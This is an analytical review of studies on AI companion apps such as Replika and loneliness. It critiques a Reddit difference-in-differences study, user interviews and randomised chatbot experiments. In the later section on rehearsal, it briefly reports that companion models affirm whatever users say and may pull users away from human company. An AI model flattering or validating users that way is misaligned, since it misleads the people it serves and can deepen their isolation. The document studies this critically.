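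The Reddit users did not rate their own loneliness. Only interviewees did, and they answered the three UCLA questions once, before their interviews, so their answers cannot show a change either. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of what happens on Reddit when companies withdraw or alter AI companions, uses a similar classifier to calculate the daily share of lonely posts and comments. It describes its outcomes as "community-level psychosocial expression", which is a good description of what such a classifier can detect. Loneliness language will rise when a man who has felt lonely for years first admits it in a Replika forum, even if he feels better for having said it, and will fall when someone stops mentioning loneliness because nobody replied.

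## Whether the Reddit data show that Replika caused the difference

Loneliness language is an imperfect measure, but the gap between Replika users and other Reddit users still needs an explanation, and Yuan and colleagues make a reasonable case that Replika caused it. They matched people on the previous year's distress, so they compared users who had been similarly distressed, and difference-in-differences removes the effect of lasting traits such as candour. The result held against all three comparison groups, and they saw no sign that the groups were diverging before the start date.

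The researchers also argue that a randomised trial would have been a poor alternative. They say that people take up a companion for their own reasons, and that assigning one at random is "neither practical nor ethical" and would disturb the behaviour being studied. Other researchers have run such experiments, though for shorter periods.

Several other explanations are possible. The most serious are probably the posts people wrote in the Replika forums and a statistical effect called regression to the mean.

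### Crises around the start date

People may start using Replika because something has just gone wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman normally writes 10 lonely posts per thousand, but writes 50 per thousand for the six months after her husband dies. She first posts in a Replika forum two weeks after his death. Her average for the year before that post is about 11.5, because 50 of the 52 weeks were normal, so matching pairs her with people who write 11 or 12 in an ordinary year. Her average for the year after is about 28.5. The method would attribute a rise of about 17 lonely posts per thousand to Replika, although her bereavement caused all of it.

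Difference-in-differences doesn't solve this, because new grief is not a lasting trait. Zeldow and Hatfield (2021), in *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*, simulated traits that change over time and fixed traits whose effect changes. Living alone could be one of these fixed traits, if it becomes harder as friends marry and move away. They compared corrections for traits that researchers have observed, but nobody recorded the Reddit users' bereavements.

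If many people took up Replika at the beginning of a crisis, their loneliness language should have risen in the second year, and it hardly did. This is the best argument against crises as the explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because a crisis could have cancelled out a decline like the one in the comparison groups. Crises are a more natural explanation for the suicidal-thinking result, where about half the gap came from a rise among Replika users.

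### What a first forum post means

Many people had probably used Replika for some time before the first forum post that sets their start date, which arguably makes the estimate too small. If a man talked to Replika for six months before posting, half of his "before" year already includes any effect the app had on him.

That argument works only if the timing of the first post is unrelated to mood. People who have used the app happily for a year may first look for a forum when their companion starts behaving differently, or when they realise how attached they have become. A first post in an Alexa forum is more likely to be about a speaker that won't connect. For people with no AI posts, the researchers set the placebo date to a day when the person had posted something, possibly a comment on a film. The start date may therefore fall at a more emotional time for Replika users than for everyone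 else.

### Posts inside the Replika forums

By definition, nobody had posted in any of the seven Replika forums before their start date, so all their posts there fall in the second year. Yuan and colleagues collected people's entire Reddit timelines and do not mention leaving these posts out. If they kept them in, they partly measured a change of topic, because people were now also writing about a companion, their feelings for it and why they had wanted one.

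A few such posts could produce the result. Suppose someone writes 500 posts and comments in the second year, 25 of them in Replika forums, and the classifier labels three of those 25 as lonely. In the other 475, lonely posts have fallen to 7 per thousand, about the level estimated earlier for the comparison groups, which adds 3.3. The total is 6.3 in 500, or 12.7 per thousand, close to the earlier estimate of 12.9 for Replika users. In this example, the person's writing everywhere else became less lonely, just as other people's did, and the whole difference comes from the 25 posts in Replika forums. The numbers were chosen to match the estimates, so the example shows only that this explanation is possible.

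A change of topic would also explain the rise in interpersonal focus, because people use more words about relationships when they write about themselves and their Replika.

The comparison groups partly address this problem. ChatGPT users presumably also began posting in a new forum on their start date, so comparing Replika users with them accounts for the effect of joining one. It doesn't account for the forum's subject, because posts about prompts rarely touch on loneliness. Posts in Replika forums arguably should count, since users are most likely to say how they feel there, but including them gives the second year an outlet for such feelings that the first year lacked.

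### The removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023

At least one event during the study period clearly upset Replika users. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content in the app. The company tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic roleplay for subscribers in every country. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote on Reddit about heartbreak and rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had signed up before February return to the old version.

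De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, treated the episode as a natural experiment. They collected all archived posts from January and February 2023 in forums with "replika" in their names (12,793 posts by 3,784 people) and used language models to classify each post's tone and emotion.

| Posts in Replika forums | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
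|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

The share of negative posts rose from about a quarter to 38%. It did not rise at the same time of year in 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the increase.

Two of the researchers also read samples of the posts. Of 100 the program had classified as sad, 65 expressed sadness explicitly, and 60 linked it to changes in the writer's Replika. Of 100 they checked for serious mental health struggles, 34 mentioned them and 32 blamed the changes. The program's labels were often wrong, but people who did express distress nearly always connected it with the update.

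De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison cannot establish causation, so they added a randomised experiment in which 320 users of AI companions imagined an update. Those who read that their companion had turned cold averaged 51 out of 100 on a measure of mourning, compared with 8 for those who read that nothing had changed. Offering a way back to the old companion lowered the average from 51 to 39. Participants were predicting their reactions to an imagined loss, but the results are consistent with the Reddit posts.

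In 2026 the team published a later version in Nature Human Behaviour, *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, which adds ChatGPT's change to GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, it covers 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after the two updates. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. About a fifth of the Replika posts that expressed loss also mentioned mental health. The starting share of negative Replika posts was a quarter in the preprint, well above the 13% here, so the size of the increase seems to depend on how the team selected or classified the posts.

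Close to a fifth of the posts in the Aalto sample may date from the 26 days beginning 3 February, although the sample covers 763 days. If all the posts in the 2024 preprint were also in Aalto's collection, they would make up 27% of its 47,923 posts and come from 36% of its 10,643 people. The true figures are probably lower, because De Freitas and colleagues included smaller forums as well as r/replika. The rule for identifying users could further raise the share from those days, since someone mourning the change would naturally write "my Replika".

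How the removal affects the estimate depends on when each person started posting. If someone's first forum post was a complaint about the removal, their start date coincides with it. The removal falls in the "after" year for someone who started in the summer of 2022, and in the "before" year for someone who started in the year after it. It falls outside the window for anyone who started more than a year before or after it.

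Even so, the episode probably can't explain the whole loneliness result. If a third of the users accounted for all of it, each would have had to write about nine extra lonely posts or comments in every 500 that year. The average person in the 2024 preprint wrote 3.4 posts in two months. Comments would add to that number, but the distress would still have had to persist to explain the whole result.

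Losing a companion is a consequence of having one, so it can also fairly be counted among Replika's effects. But the headlines describe a different effect. If a company's decision hurts people who were content with their companions, that isn't evidence that talking to the companions was making them lonely.

The Aalto team has since studied such changes directly. *Disrupted Companionship* lists 30 of them, including Replika's. For 19 of them, it analyses a total of 7.1 million posts and comments, written from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. On average, the odds of suicidal language rose by 11.5% when a change happened, and the odds of anxiety language by 10.1%. Loneliness language showed no clear average rise, but its odds rose 35% more when a company cut off part of the relationship than when it did not. So classifiers of this kind do seem to pick up reactions to company decisions.

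### Regression to the mean

Matching on earlier loneliness sounds like a pure improvement, but it can create a difference where there is none. A person's loneliness language in any one year reflects their usual level plus whatever was unusual about that year. Suppose that Replika users average 13 lonely posts per thousand in the long run and voice-assistant users average 5. To match the two groups at 12.5, the researchers must pick voice-assistant users far above their group's average, and many of those people will have had an unusually bad year. The next year, most of them will drift back. If three-tenths of a person's distance from the group average persists, the second-year figures are:

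$$\text{Voice assistants: } 5 + 0.3 \times (12.5 - 5) = 7.25$$

$$\text{Replika users: } 13 + 0.3 \times (12.5 - 13) = 12.85$$

Loneliness language falls by 42% in the comparison group and stays flat among Replika users, even though the app has had no effect. These numbers are also invented, but the pattern closely resembles the Aalto results.

Daw and Hatfield (2018) demonstrated the problem by simulating data in which the intervention had no effect. When the groups differed in their starting levels, ordinary difference-in-differences correctly found no effect, but matching on the earlier figures introduced a bias. They also varied how closely one period's figures resembled the next period's, which the three-tenths represents in the example.

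Matching discarded 57% of the voice-assistant users, 56% of the general-chatbot users and 33% of the people with no AI posts. The declines in loneliness language follow the same order (0.47, 0.43 and 0.30), as one would expect if stricter matching selected more people who were having unusual years. With only three groups, this could easily be a coincidence.

There is also reason to doubt that regression to the mean explains the whole difference. The researchers matched on a score built from more than 500 traits, only one of which was loneliness, so the effect should be weaker than in the example. Regression to the mean should also have lowered other kinds of distress, yet depression, anxiety and stress language all rose among voice-assistant users. Loneliness may still be more prone to the effect, because lonely posts are so rare that someone who writes six one year could write three the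 next by chance. Matching itself is sensible, because people who looked alike beforehand seem more likely to change alike afterwards.

Matching people on their posts from the last few weeks before the start date could catch a crisis such as a recent bereavement, but it could also make this problem worse, because a few weeks of posts are even noisier than a year's. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, illustrates the difficulty with bereavement counselling. People who will later receive counselling may already be growing less satisfied before the death. If researchers match them with others whose satisfaction is falling, some of those others will have dipped by chance and will soon recover.

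### False positives

A classifier that is 90% accurate can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose 10 in 1,000 posts express loneliness, and the classifier labels 90% of those posts and 90% of the rest correctly. It would flag 9 of the 10 lonely posts but also 99 of the other 990, so only 9 of the 108 flagged posts, or 8%, would express loneliness. The accuracy test would not have revealed this because the labelled examples contained roughly equal numbers of lonely and non-lonely posts.

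The classifier probably makes fewer such errors on ordinary Reddit posts. If it flagged only about 12.5 posts per thousand, as estimated earlier, it cannot have wrongly flagged 99 per thousand. Most of the flagged posts could still be false positives, though. For example, if 3 posts per thousand were truly lonely and the false-positive rate were 1%, the classifier would flag about 2.7 of the lonely posts and 10 others.

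These errors have little effect on the difference-in-differences estimate if they stay constant. A 1% false-positive rate adds about ten posts per thousand to every average, before and after, and the subtraction removes them. This holds even if one group has a higher false-positive rate than another, as long as neither rate changes. The errors distort percentage changes more. If truly lonely posts doubled from 3 to 6 per thousand, the flagged total would rise from 12.7 to 15.3, an increase of only 21%.

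The errors do not cancel out when one group starts writing in a way that the classifier mislabels. A contented user who says that her Replika keeps her company when she is alone at night uses much the same words as people in r/lonely. In the example with 25 forum posts, all three flagged posts could be like this. The classifier for suicidal thinking can also mislabel offers of support, so it may have counted the hotline links that moderators posted in February 2023 as suicidal language.

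### Earlier trends and calendar dates

Yuan and colleagues judged the earlier trends by eye from smoothed curves. Smoothing could easily hide a spike in the last few weeks before the start date, when a crisis would appear. Their written conclusion that there was no systematic divergence covers only the voice-assistant users and the people with no AI posts. It omits the general-chatbot users, the closest comparison group, although the figure shows their curves. The team may just have overlooked this when they added the group.

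Differences in calendar dates between the groups could also have affected the results. The researchers describe aligning dates only for the people with no AI posts. Few people can have posted about ChatGPT before its release in November 2022, while Alexa came out in 2014. If some voice-assistant users were in pandemic lockdowns during their "before" year but not their "after" year, their loneliness language would have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. The regression counts days from the start date and has no term for the calendar date.

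The comparison with the group that had no AI posts best addresses the problem of mismatched dates, because that group's dates match those of the Replika users, who still appear lonelier. But this comparison also gives the smallest loneliness estimates of the three, so mismatched dates may have inflated the estimates from the other two.

The regression equation also treats each person's roughly 730 days as separate observations, although one person's days tend to be similar. Unless the researchers corrected for this, their difference-in-differences results look more certain than they are.

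### The researchers' own limits and some useful reanalyses

Yuan and colleagues say that their study cannot establish true causality. They could not measure changes in people's lives, and they note that difference-in-differences cannot fully account for outside events such as global news. They also expect people who post about companions on Reddit to be more engaged than typical users. They warn against using the results to diagnose individuals or justify restrictive policies. But the paper lists "causal inference-based assessments" among its contributions and refers throughout to the effects of using companions. It is safer to say that loneliness language declined among the comparison users but not among the Replika users.

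The researchers recommend experiments and studies that track people more closely over time. Several useful checks would need no new participants:

- Leave out posts in the Replika forums, and in each comparison group's own AI forums.
- Leave out people who started before April 2023, to limit the influence of the roleplay removal.
- Run the difference-in-differences analysis without matching, to look for regression to the mean.
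- Plot weekly averages around the start date, with margins of error.
- Add the calendar month to the regression.
- Have people read a random sample of flagged posts from each group and year, without knowing which group the writer belonged to.

The first check is probably the most informative and one of the easiest. If the gap disappeared in that check, the study would mainly have measured what people write about in Replika forums. If the gap remained both there and in the analysis without matching, the main explanation other than the app would be a change in people's lives at about the time they started posting.

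## What interviewed users said and the explanation drawn from it

The Reddit data cannot show why people took up Replika or whether they saw less of their friends afterwards. Yuan and colleagues asked 18 users of AI companions about such things, and used the answers to propose an explanation for the loneliness result. They think an effortless companion makes human company feel like hard work, so people seek less of it.

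### The participants

The team used Reddit forums and Facebook groups for companion users, such as "Replika: Romantic Relationships", to recruit adults who lived in the United States and were actively using a companion app. It received 573 responses between April and June 2025. The researchers asked questions about the apps to catch people who were only pretending to use one, then chose 15 applicants of varied ages and ethnic backgrounds. Each spoke to a researcher by video call for an hour and received a $20 gift card. The team later interviewed three more people, who raised no new themes, and took this as a sign that it had done enough interviews.

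Ten of the 18 interviewees were men, and all but two were 35 or younger. Only 11 listed Replika among the apps they used, while 15 listed Character.AI. One man, P13, mentioned "my replika", but his entry lists only a rival app, Kindroid. He may have left Replika off his list or used its name for companions in general. The Reddit analysis is about Replika users and the interviews are about users of companion apps more broadly, so the interviews can explain the Reddit result only if the apps affect people in similar ways.

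In the published paper, the loneliness questionnaire covers all 18 interviewees. They averaged 2.28 out of 3 for both lacking companionship and feeling isolated, and 2.17 for feeling left out. These averages add up to about 6.7 on the scale from 3 to 9, which the researchers describe as moderate loneliness.

The study recruited only active users, so the interviews probably miss some of the best and worst outcomes. Someone who gained confidence by talking to a chatbot, made friends and deleted the app could not take part, and neither could someone who quit because the app made them miserable.

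### Knapp's stages of a relationship

The researchers organised what they heard using a model that the communication scholar Mark Knapp published in 1978. Knapp divided a relationship into ten stages. In the five stages of coming together, two people meet (initiating), make small talk to find out what they have in common (experimenting), confide in each other (intensifying), merge their lives and circles of friends (integrating) and make a formal commitment such as marriage (bonding). The five stages of coming apart roughly reverse this process. The couple focus on their differences (differentiating), stop discussing sensitive subjects (circumscribing), carry on without enthusiasm (stagnating), keep away from each other (avoiding) and separate (terminating).

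Yuan and colleagues condensed the first half of this model into three stages for AI companions. In the first, initial interaction and experimentation, people try an app out of curiosity, because friends use it or because they have nobody to talk to. P7, for example, became curious when friends told her about Replika. In the second, relationship escalation, users give the companion a personality, confide in it more and begin to rely on it. P1, whose girlfriend had died, chose a celebrity character on Character.AI who resembled her and made that character his new girlfriend. By the third, relationship bonding, the companion is part of daily life and users find the thought of losing it upsetting. The team says little about how these relationships break down, because the interviewees were still using their companions, but some expected to feel grief or abandonment if they lost access.

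The researchers devised these stages to arrange 18 accounts. They interviewed each person only once, so they did not watch anyone move from one stage to the next. Some people may bond with a companion within days, while others may experiment for years.

In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) see some similarities between these relationships and human ones. People and chatbots can influence each other and talk often about many subjects, and people can find the replies supportive. But the comparison has limits, as Yuan and colleagues recognise. A relationship with a companion can intensify without effort from both sides, and it can end because of a technical failure or a change in company policy. Knapp's bonding stage is also usually public. Two people who marry show friends and family that they should be treated as a couple, whereas some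 interviewees met with disapproval when others learned about their chatbots.

### What the participants described

Participants liked being able to talk without anyone judging them. P5 described his chatbot as a friend "which talks to me whenever I want", and P8 said that his helped him to reflect on his emotions when he was stressed. Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health policy, and her colleagues had found similar views when they read nearly 600 Reddit posts by Replika users from 2017 to 2021. In several posts, the writer preferred the app to real friends because it listened and did not judge, according to Scientific American. P4, a widower, did not feel entirely safe, though. He tried to find out whether his account could identify him, because he "didn't want anything traceable".

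P4 also used a chatbot for practice. He and a friend kept running out of things to say, so he picked a fictional character who was like her and practiced with that character what he wanted to tell his friend. He felt better prepared afterward, because he had an idea of how the conversation might go and had put his thoughts in order. The paper does not report how the real conversation went, so his account is not evidence that the friendship improved. P13 said that he and his companion argued with strangers online "like a team". The researchers count this as wider social participation, although arguing online is a poor substitute for friendship.

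Some participants found the replies disappointing or upsetting. P9 said that her companion did not understand her problems as fully as a real person would, and that some responses were "what I get from robots". P10 said a chatbot advised looking for more people to be with, "but then there was no one with me". P7 occasionally received a reply that touched on her past and forced her to relive it. Yuan and colleagues think such replies hurt more as the relationship deepens, because people share more serious troubles with the companion.

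P7 is also the main source on stigma. She said that most people she had tried to introduce to chatbots "have always had a negative response". But her interest in chatbots came from her own friends, so the people she knew can't all have disapproved. P14, a single man aged 18 to 24, said: "My family and friends complain about me interacting with chatbots too much." The researchers use this quotation to illustrate addictive use and the associated stigma, but his family and friends may just have wanted to see more of him.

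An earlier study combined Reddit posts with interviews of 21 Replika users and found similar themes, according to the review *Human 2.0?*. Those users, too, said that AI friends were always available and tended to agree with them. They said the apps could become addictive but also reduced loneliness. Users' accounts are therefore mixed. Most of the benefits the Aalto interviewees described are about how they felt at the time.

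### The perceived-cost explanation

Yuan and colleagues link these themes in an explanation of why loneliness might increase. Laid out in order, it runs as follows:

1. A person who is lonely or nervous around others tries a companion, because talking to it is easy and carries little risk.
2. The person comes to rely on it, since it is always available and asks for nothing in return.
3. Seeing people now feels like hard work by comparison.
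4. Other people react badly to the relationship, which also discourages the user from reaching out to them.
5. The user has less human contact, feels lonelier and turns to the companion again.

The third step is that phoning a friend can seem like more effort when the alternative is a chatbot that answers at once and has no problems to listen to. The actual effort, which includes listening to the friend's problems as well as talking about one's own, has not changed.

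The paper offers little direct evidence that participants withdrew from people. Under the heading of social withdrawal, it includes two quotations, both from P9, a woman aged 18 to 24 who is married or has a partner. In one, she says of Replika's effect on her friendships, "I don't really see the need for having a social circle". In the other, she says she has tried to put human connection first, but "it never really works" and she ends up in bed alone, chatting.

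P9 clearly attributes her lack of interest in friends to Replika, which supports the explanation. But she does not say that people have come to feel like too much effort; the researchers infer it. She pictures herself going out, taking a deep breath and enjoying nature instead of chatting, so her difficulty may be with leaving the house at all, as it is for many people with depression.

P9 may not be the only participant who withdrew. According to the paper's discussion, some participants gave friends or family a lower priority, but the discussion includes no quotations from them and no count. The evidence for the stigma step is even weaker. P7 met with disapproval, but she does not say in the quotation that she stopped seeing the people who disapproved.

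The researchers write that they conducted the interviews to explain their Reddit results, not to produce findings that apply to users in general. This fairly answers the objection that 18 people are too few to show how common withdrawal is, but it does less to show that the explanation is correct. One detailed case can show that an effect exists, but the effect would have to occur in many users, or be very strong in a few, to account for a difference between the averages of thousands of Reddit users.

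In the final step, less contact leaves someone lonelier. This can happen only if a companion is good enough to replace a call to a friend but can't replace the friendship. Both could be true of P9, who said that Replika was enough for her and also that it did not fully understand her.

The explanation also has to fit the Reddit result, in which loneliness language hardly rose among Replika users but fell among everyone else. Perceived cost would then have kept people lonely more than it made them lonelier, which is plausible. If a chatbot made the evenings bearable, someone going through a lonely few months might put off the calls and invitations that would have ended their loneliness.

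Some better evidence for the third step comes from *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a separate study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. One participant said that talking to her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Another cared less about finding a human partner, and others spent more time with their companions at the expense of friends and offline activities. Some described the relationship as one-sided because they could concentrate almost entirely on their own needs. The participants reported the changes in behaviour, but the explanation again comes from the researchers, who suggest that getting used to a one-sided relationship may make the demands of human relationships feel like a burden.

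### Other explanations

Displacement is a simpler idea: time spent with a chatbot is time not spent with other people, even if people seem no more tiring than before. Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to work by Robert Kraut and colleagues in 1998 and by Norman Nie in 2001, and they extend it to chatbots used for practical tasks. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to fix a tap does not ask a neighbour, and so misses the conversation that would have come with the advice. Kraut also co-wrote *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which applies displacement to Character.AI and reports that heavier users spent less time with people in person. The paper adds that time with a chatbot may be a poor substitute, because human relationships involve shared experiences and investment from both sides.

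A companion might also reduce contact with other people by relieving loneliness. John and Stephanie Cacioppo proposed that loneliness evolved as a warning signal. *Touched by loneliness* says it sends people to look for company, as hunger sends them to look for food. A companion could then work like a snack before dinner, which takes away the appetite without providing much of a meal. The user would feel better that evening and have less reason to ring anyone. This is an extrapolation, since the Cacioppos' theory is not about chatbots. However, *This too shall pass?*, a recent study that draws on the theory, says that lonely people may look for substitutes for the relationships they lack as well as trying to restore them.

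The same theory can explain withdrawal without giving the companion much of a role. Lonely people may also become alert to social dangers and avoid others to protect themselves, as *Hello Darkness, My Old Friend* explains. According to *All the Lonely People*, a review of research on loneliness and work, this happens when attempts to reconnect fail and the loneliness persists. People come to expect the worst from others, become defensive or keep away, and end up more isolated. P9's comment that her attempts never work sounds a lot like this. Someone in that position might drift away from friends with or without Replika, and then find a chatbot the only partner that feels safe.

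P4's practice conversation suggests a more hopeful account, that rehearsing with a chatbot makes people more confident with other people. One reason for using companions, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, is that they can serve as "training wheels" for social life. The article cites a Stanford study in which autistic adults practised conversations with a chatbot called Noora and developed empathy skills that carried over to real interactions.

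Noora is a specialised practice tool, however, and the usual companion may be a worse teacher. Alex Cardinell, chief executive of the companion app Nomi.AI, told Axios that AI models affirm whatever a user tells them and that this is the hardest problem in the field. Someone who practises only with a companion that always agrees may be less prepared for disagreement with friends. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) cites research in which users reported that companions help them rehearse ways of coping and stay calm when dealing with people. It also cites researchers' suggestions that constant validation may gradually turn users' preferences away from human company.

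Finally, companions may fill gaps that other people have left. Sara Megan Kay, who writes about her relationship with an AI husband, told Axios that people like her know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid." She had spent years trying to get what she needed from the people in her life before she found Replika in 2021. Jaime Banks, who studies human communication at Syracuse University, heard similar stories from users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023. Many said that they had experienced loss or isolation, were introverts or identified as autistic, and that the companion was a more satisfying friend than those they had met in real life. P1 and P4, who had both lost partners, fit this account too. Rose Guingrich, a psychology researcher at Princeton, told Nature that anyone studying heavy users should ask what alternatives those users have and how accessible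 they are.

These explanations lead to different expectations, which their proponents do not always state. The table shows what would probably happen if each were the full explanation.

| Explanation | Contact with people during use | Loneliness during use | If the companion disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cost | Falls as reliance on the companion grows | Rises, perhaps after some early relief | Contact recovers slowly, because people still seem like hard work |
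| Displacement | Falls in line with the hours of use | Rises as contact falls | Contact recovers as soon as the user has time |
| Quietened signal | Falls because the chats are comforting | Falls after each chat, then returns | Loneliness rises and prompts the user to contact people |
| Self-sustaining loneliness | Was already falling before use began | Was already high and stays high | The user remains withdrawn |
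| Rehearsal | Rises as confidence grows | Falls as friendships improve | The improvement lasts |
| Filling a gap | Was already low and stays low | Falls | The user is lonelier and has no more contact than before |

Loneliness scores alone will not distinguish these accounts, since several are consistent with a rise in loneliness and several with a fall. A study would also need to measure users' contact with other people, preferably both before they start using a companion and after they stop. Comparing kinds of chatbot would help too. If the perceived cost account is right, an hour with a flattering companion should do more harm than an hour with a plain assistant, whereas under the simplest version of displacement the two should do equal harm.

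More than one explanation can be true of the same person. A widower may start using an AI companion because he has nobody to talk to in the evenings, gain the confidence to call an old friend, and a year later find that calling feels like too much effort.

### Whether the bonds amount to attachment or addiction

Yuan and colleagues refer to dependency, "attachment-like dynamics" and addictive use. Some of these terms have stricter meanings in psychology than in ordinary speech, and Dolan's December 2026 report on a new review, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, suggests that researchers often use them too loosely. Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues examined 12 studies of chatbots and social robots for the journal Addictive Behaviors Reports. According to Dolan (2026), they concluded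 that people can form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

Attachment in this sense has four parts. People want to stay close to the attachment figure, turn to it when they are distressed, use it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffer when separated from it. Liking a chatbot or using it every day does not by itself amount to attachment. Relying on a chatbot to feel better becomes problematic use only when people lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite real harm.

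In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt that the chatbot gave them moderate to high social support. Feeling supported covers at most one of the four parts of attachment, so ordinary companionship can be substantial without meeting these definitions. Some researchers merge addiction and attachment. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of work on problematic AI use, describes a paper that defines addiction to generative AI as an excessive attachment that people find difficult to stop, which means that nobody could be addicted without being attached.

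Impram and colleagues' review also has weaknesses. It interprets studies without pooling their results statistically, and two of the 12 were preprints. The records of the original database search had not survived, so the team rechecked each source, dropped two and added one they had overlooked. They do not claim that the resulting set is exhaustive. A lack of proof in 12 studies also does not mean that nobody becomes attached or addicted. Other researchers are readier to use the concept of attachment. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents it as a framework for understanding how chatbots create deep emotional bonds.

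The review's main positive claim is that people's involvement with these systems falls along a wide spectrum rather than following a single path from warm feelings to a disorder. This is a useful caution about the three stages adapted from Knapp, which can suggest that experimenting leads naturally to bonding. In a survey of British and American adults reported by Axios, nearly 80% of those aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship at least once. Yet fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond or attachment to an AI system, and no age group had a higher rate.

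By these definitions, the evidence that P14 is addicted is weak, because other people's complaints do not show that he has lost control. P9 comes closer to addiction, since she has tried and failed to change her habits and no longer sees the need for friends. Whether she is attached to Replika is less clear. She turns to it with her problems, but she stays in bed, whereas a secure base should make it easier for her to go out into the world.

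## What randomised experiments have found

Yuan and colleagues thought it would be impractical and unethical to assign AI companions at random. Other researchers have run randomised experiments on several related questions, mostly by paying volunteers to chat with a bot for a few minutes a day. Crises and regression to the mean, which could explain the Reddit result, should affect randomly assigned groups about equally.

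Participants in these experiments also reported how lonely they felt, usually on a version of the UCLA scale, so the results don't depend on using a classifier to interpret Reddit posts.

### Loneliness straight after a conversation

The best-known evidence in favour of companions comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* by De Freitas and colleagues (2024 working paper). In one experiment, the researchers paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to spend 15 minutes on an activity. Some chatted with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-3. Others chatted with another participant, watched YouTube or sat alone with their thoughts. Another group chatted with Jessie after being told that Jessie was human. Everyone answered the three UCLA questions before and after the activity, on a 100-point scale.

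| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The claim that an AI companion relieves loneliness about as well as a person does comes from this experiment. The two changes in loneliness were close, but groups of 54 and 46 are too small to show that the effects are equal. The human partner was also a stranger doing a paid online task, which is a low standard for human company. Sitting alone made people lonelier, so almost any activity would look good by comparison. YouTube is a fairer comparison, and the chatbot's advantage over it was less than four points.

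The researchers recruited 601 people and analysed 227. About half of the 601 failed a question about what the survey had asked them, though the results held when the team included them all. Of those who chatted with the disguised bot, 63% didn't believe it was human, and the team excluded them. The 32 who did believe it are therefore no longer a random group, and may be more trusting than the people they are compared with.

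A later experiment with 1,381 people is more convincing. Each participant spent 15 minutes typing to GPT-4, which had been given one of three sets of instructions. The caring companion version lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, and a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses lowered it by 2.1 points. A restricted version that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no difference. The difference between the companion and the assistant was a Cohen's d of 0.38, about twice the largest effect size for loneliness in the Aalto preprint. Participants also felt much more heard by the companion, rating it 71 out of 100, compared with 25 for the assistant.

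People who rate their loneliness before and after chatting with a kind bot can probably guess what the researchers hope to see. So De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment with 713 people and asked about loneliness only at the end. Loneliness scores averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had talked to the restricted bot. Some of that gap may reflect annoyance at spending 15 minutes with a bot limited to grammar and arithmetic. Still, the results strongly suggest that a friendly chatbot makes many people feel less lonely for a while.

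### Whether the relief lasts

De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. This version used GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. A control group did nothing but answer the loneliness questions once a day. The chatbot group ended with 314 people after 23% dropped out, and the control group ended with 362 after 14% dropped out. Across the week, loneliness in the chatbot group averaged 36.6 before the daily chat and 30.7 after it. The after-chat scores were about five points lower than the control group's (p = 0.015).

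There is little sign that the benefit built up from day to day. If it had, the chatbot group should have started each day's chat less lonely than the control group. The control group was about five points above 30.7, so it must have averaged around 36, almost the same as the chatbot group before chatting. This rough calculation suggests that most of the relief had gone by the next day. Loneliness fell during the week in both groups, and the researchers think the daily questions may have felt caring. The abstract of the journal version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* is more careful than the title, describing the effect as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

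*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) looked for a more lasting change. It studied 296 students in their first semester at university, a time when many people are lonely. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day. The students completed the UCLA scale before the study and again on day 15, according to the University of British Columbia's announcement, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

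Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, as 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reported. Chatting with Sam improved students' moods immediately afterwards, but according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, these improvements did not lead to a greater sense of belonging. With about a hundred students in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit from the chatbot.

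Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, which does not fit well with the idea that feeling heard is what relieves loneliness. But students were more likely to return the empathy when texting a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people also need the chance to support someone else. That is plausible, but the experiment did not assign students to give more or less support, so it can't show that giving support made the difference.

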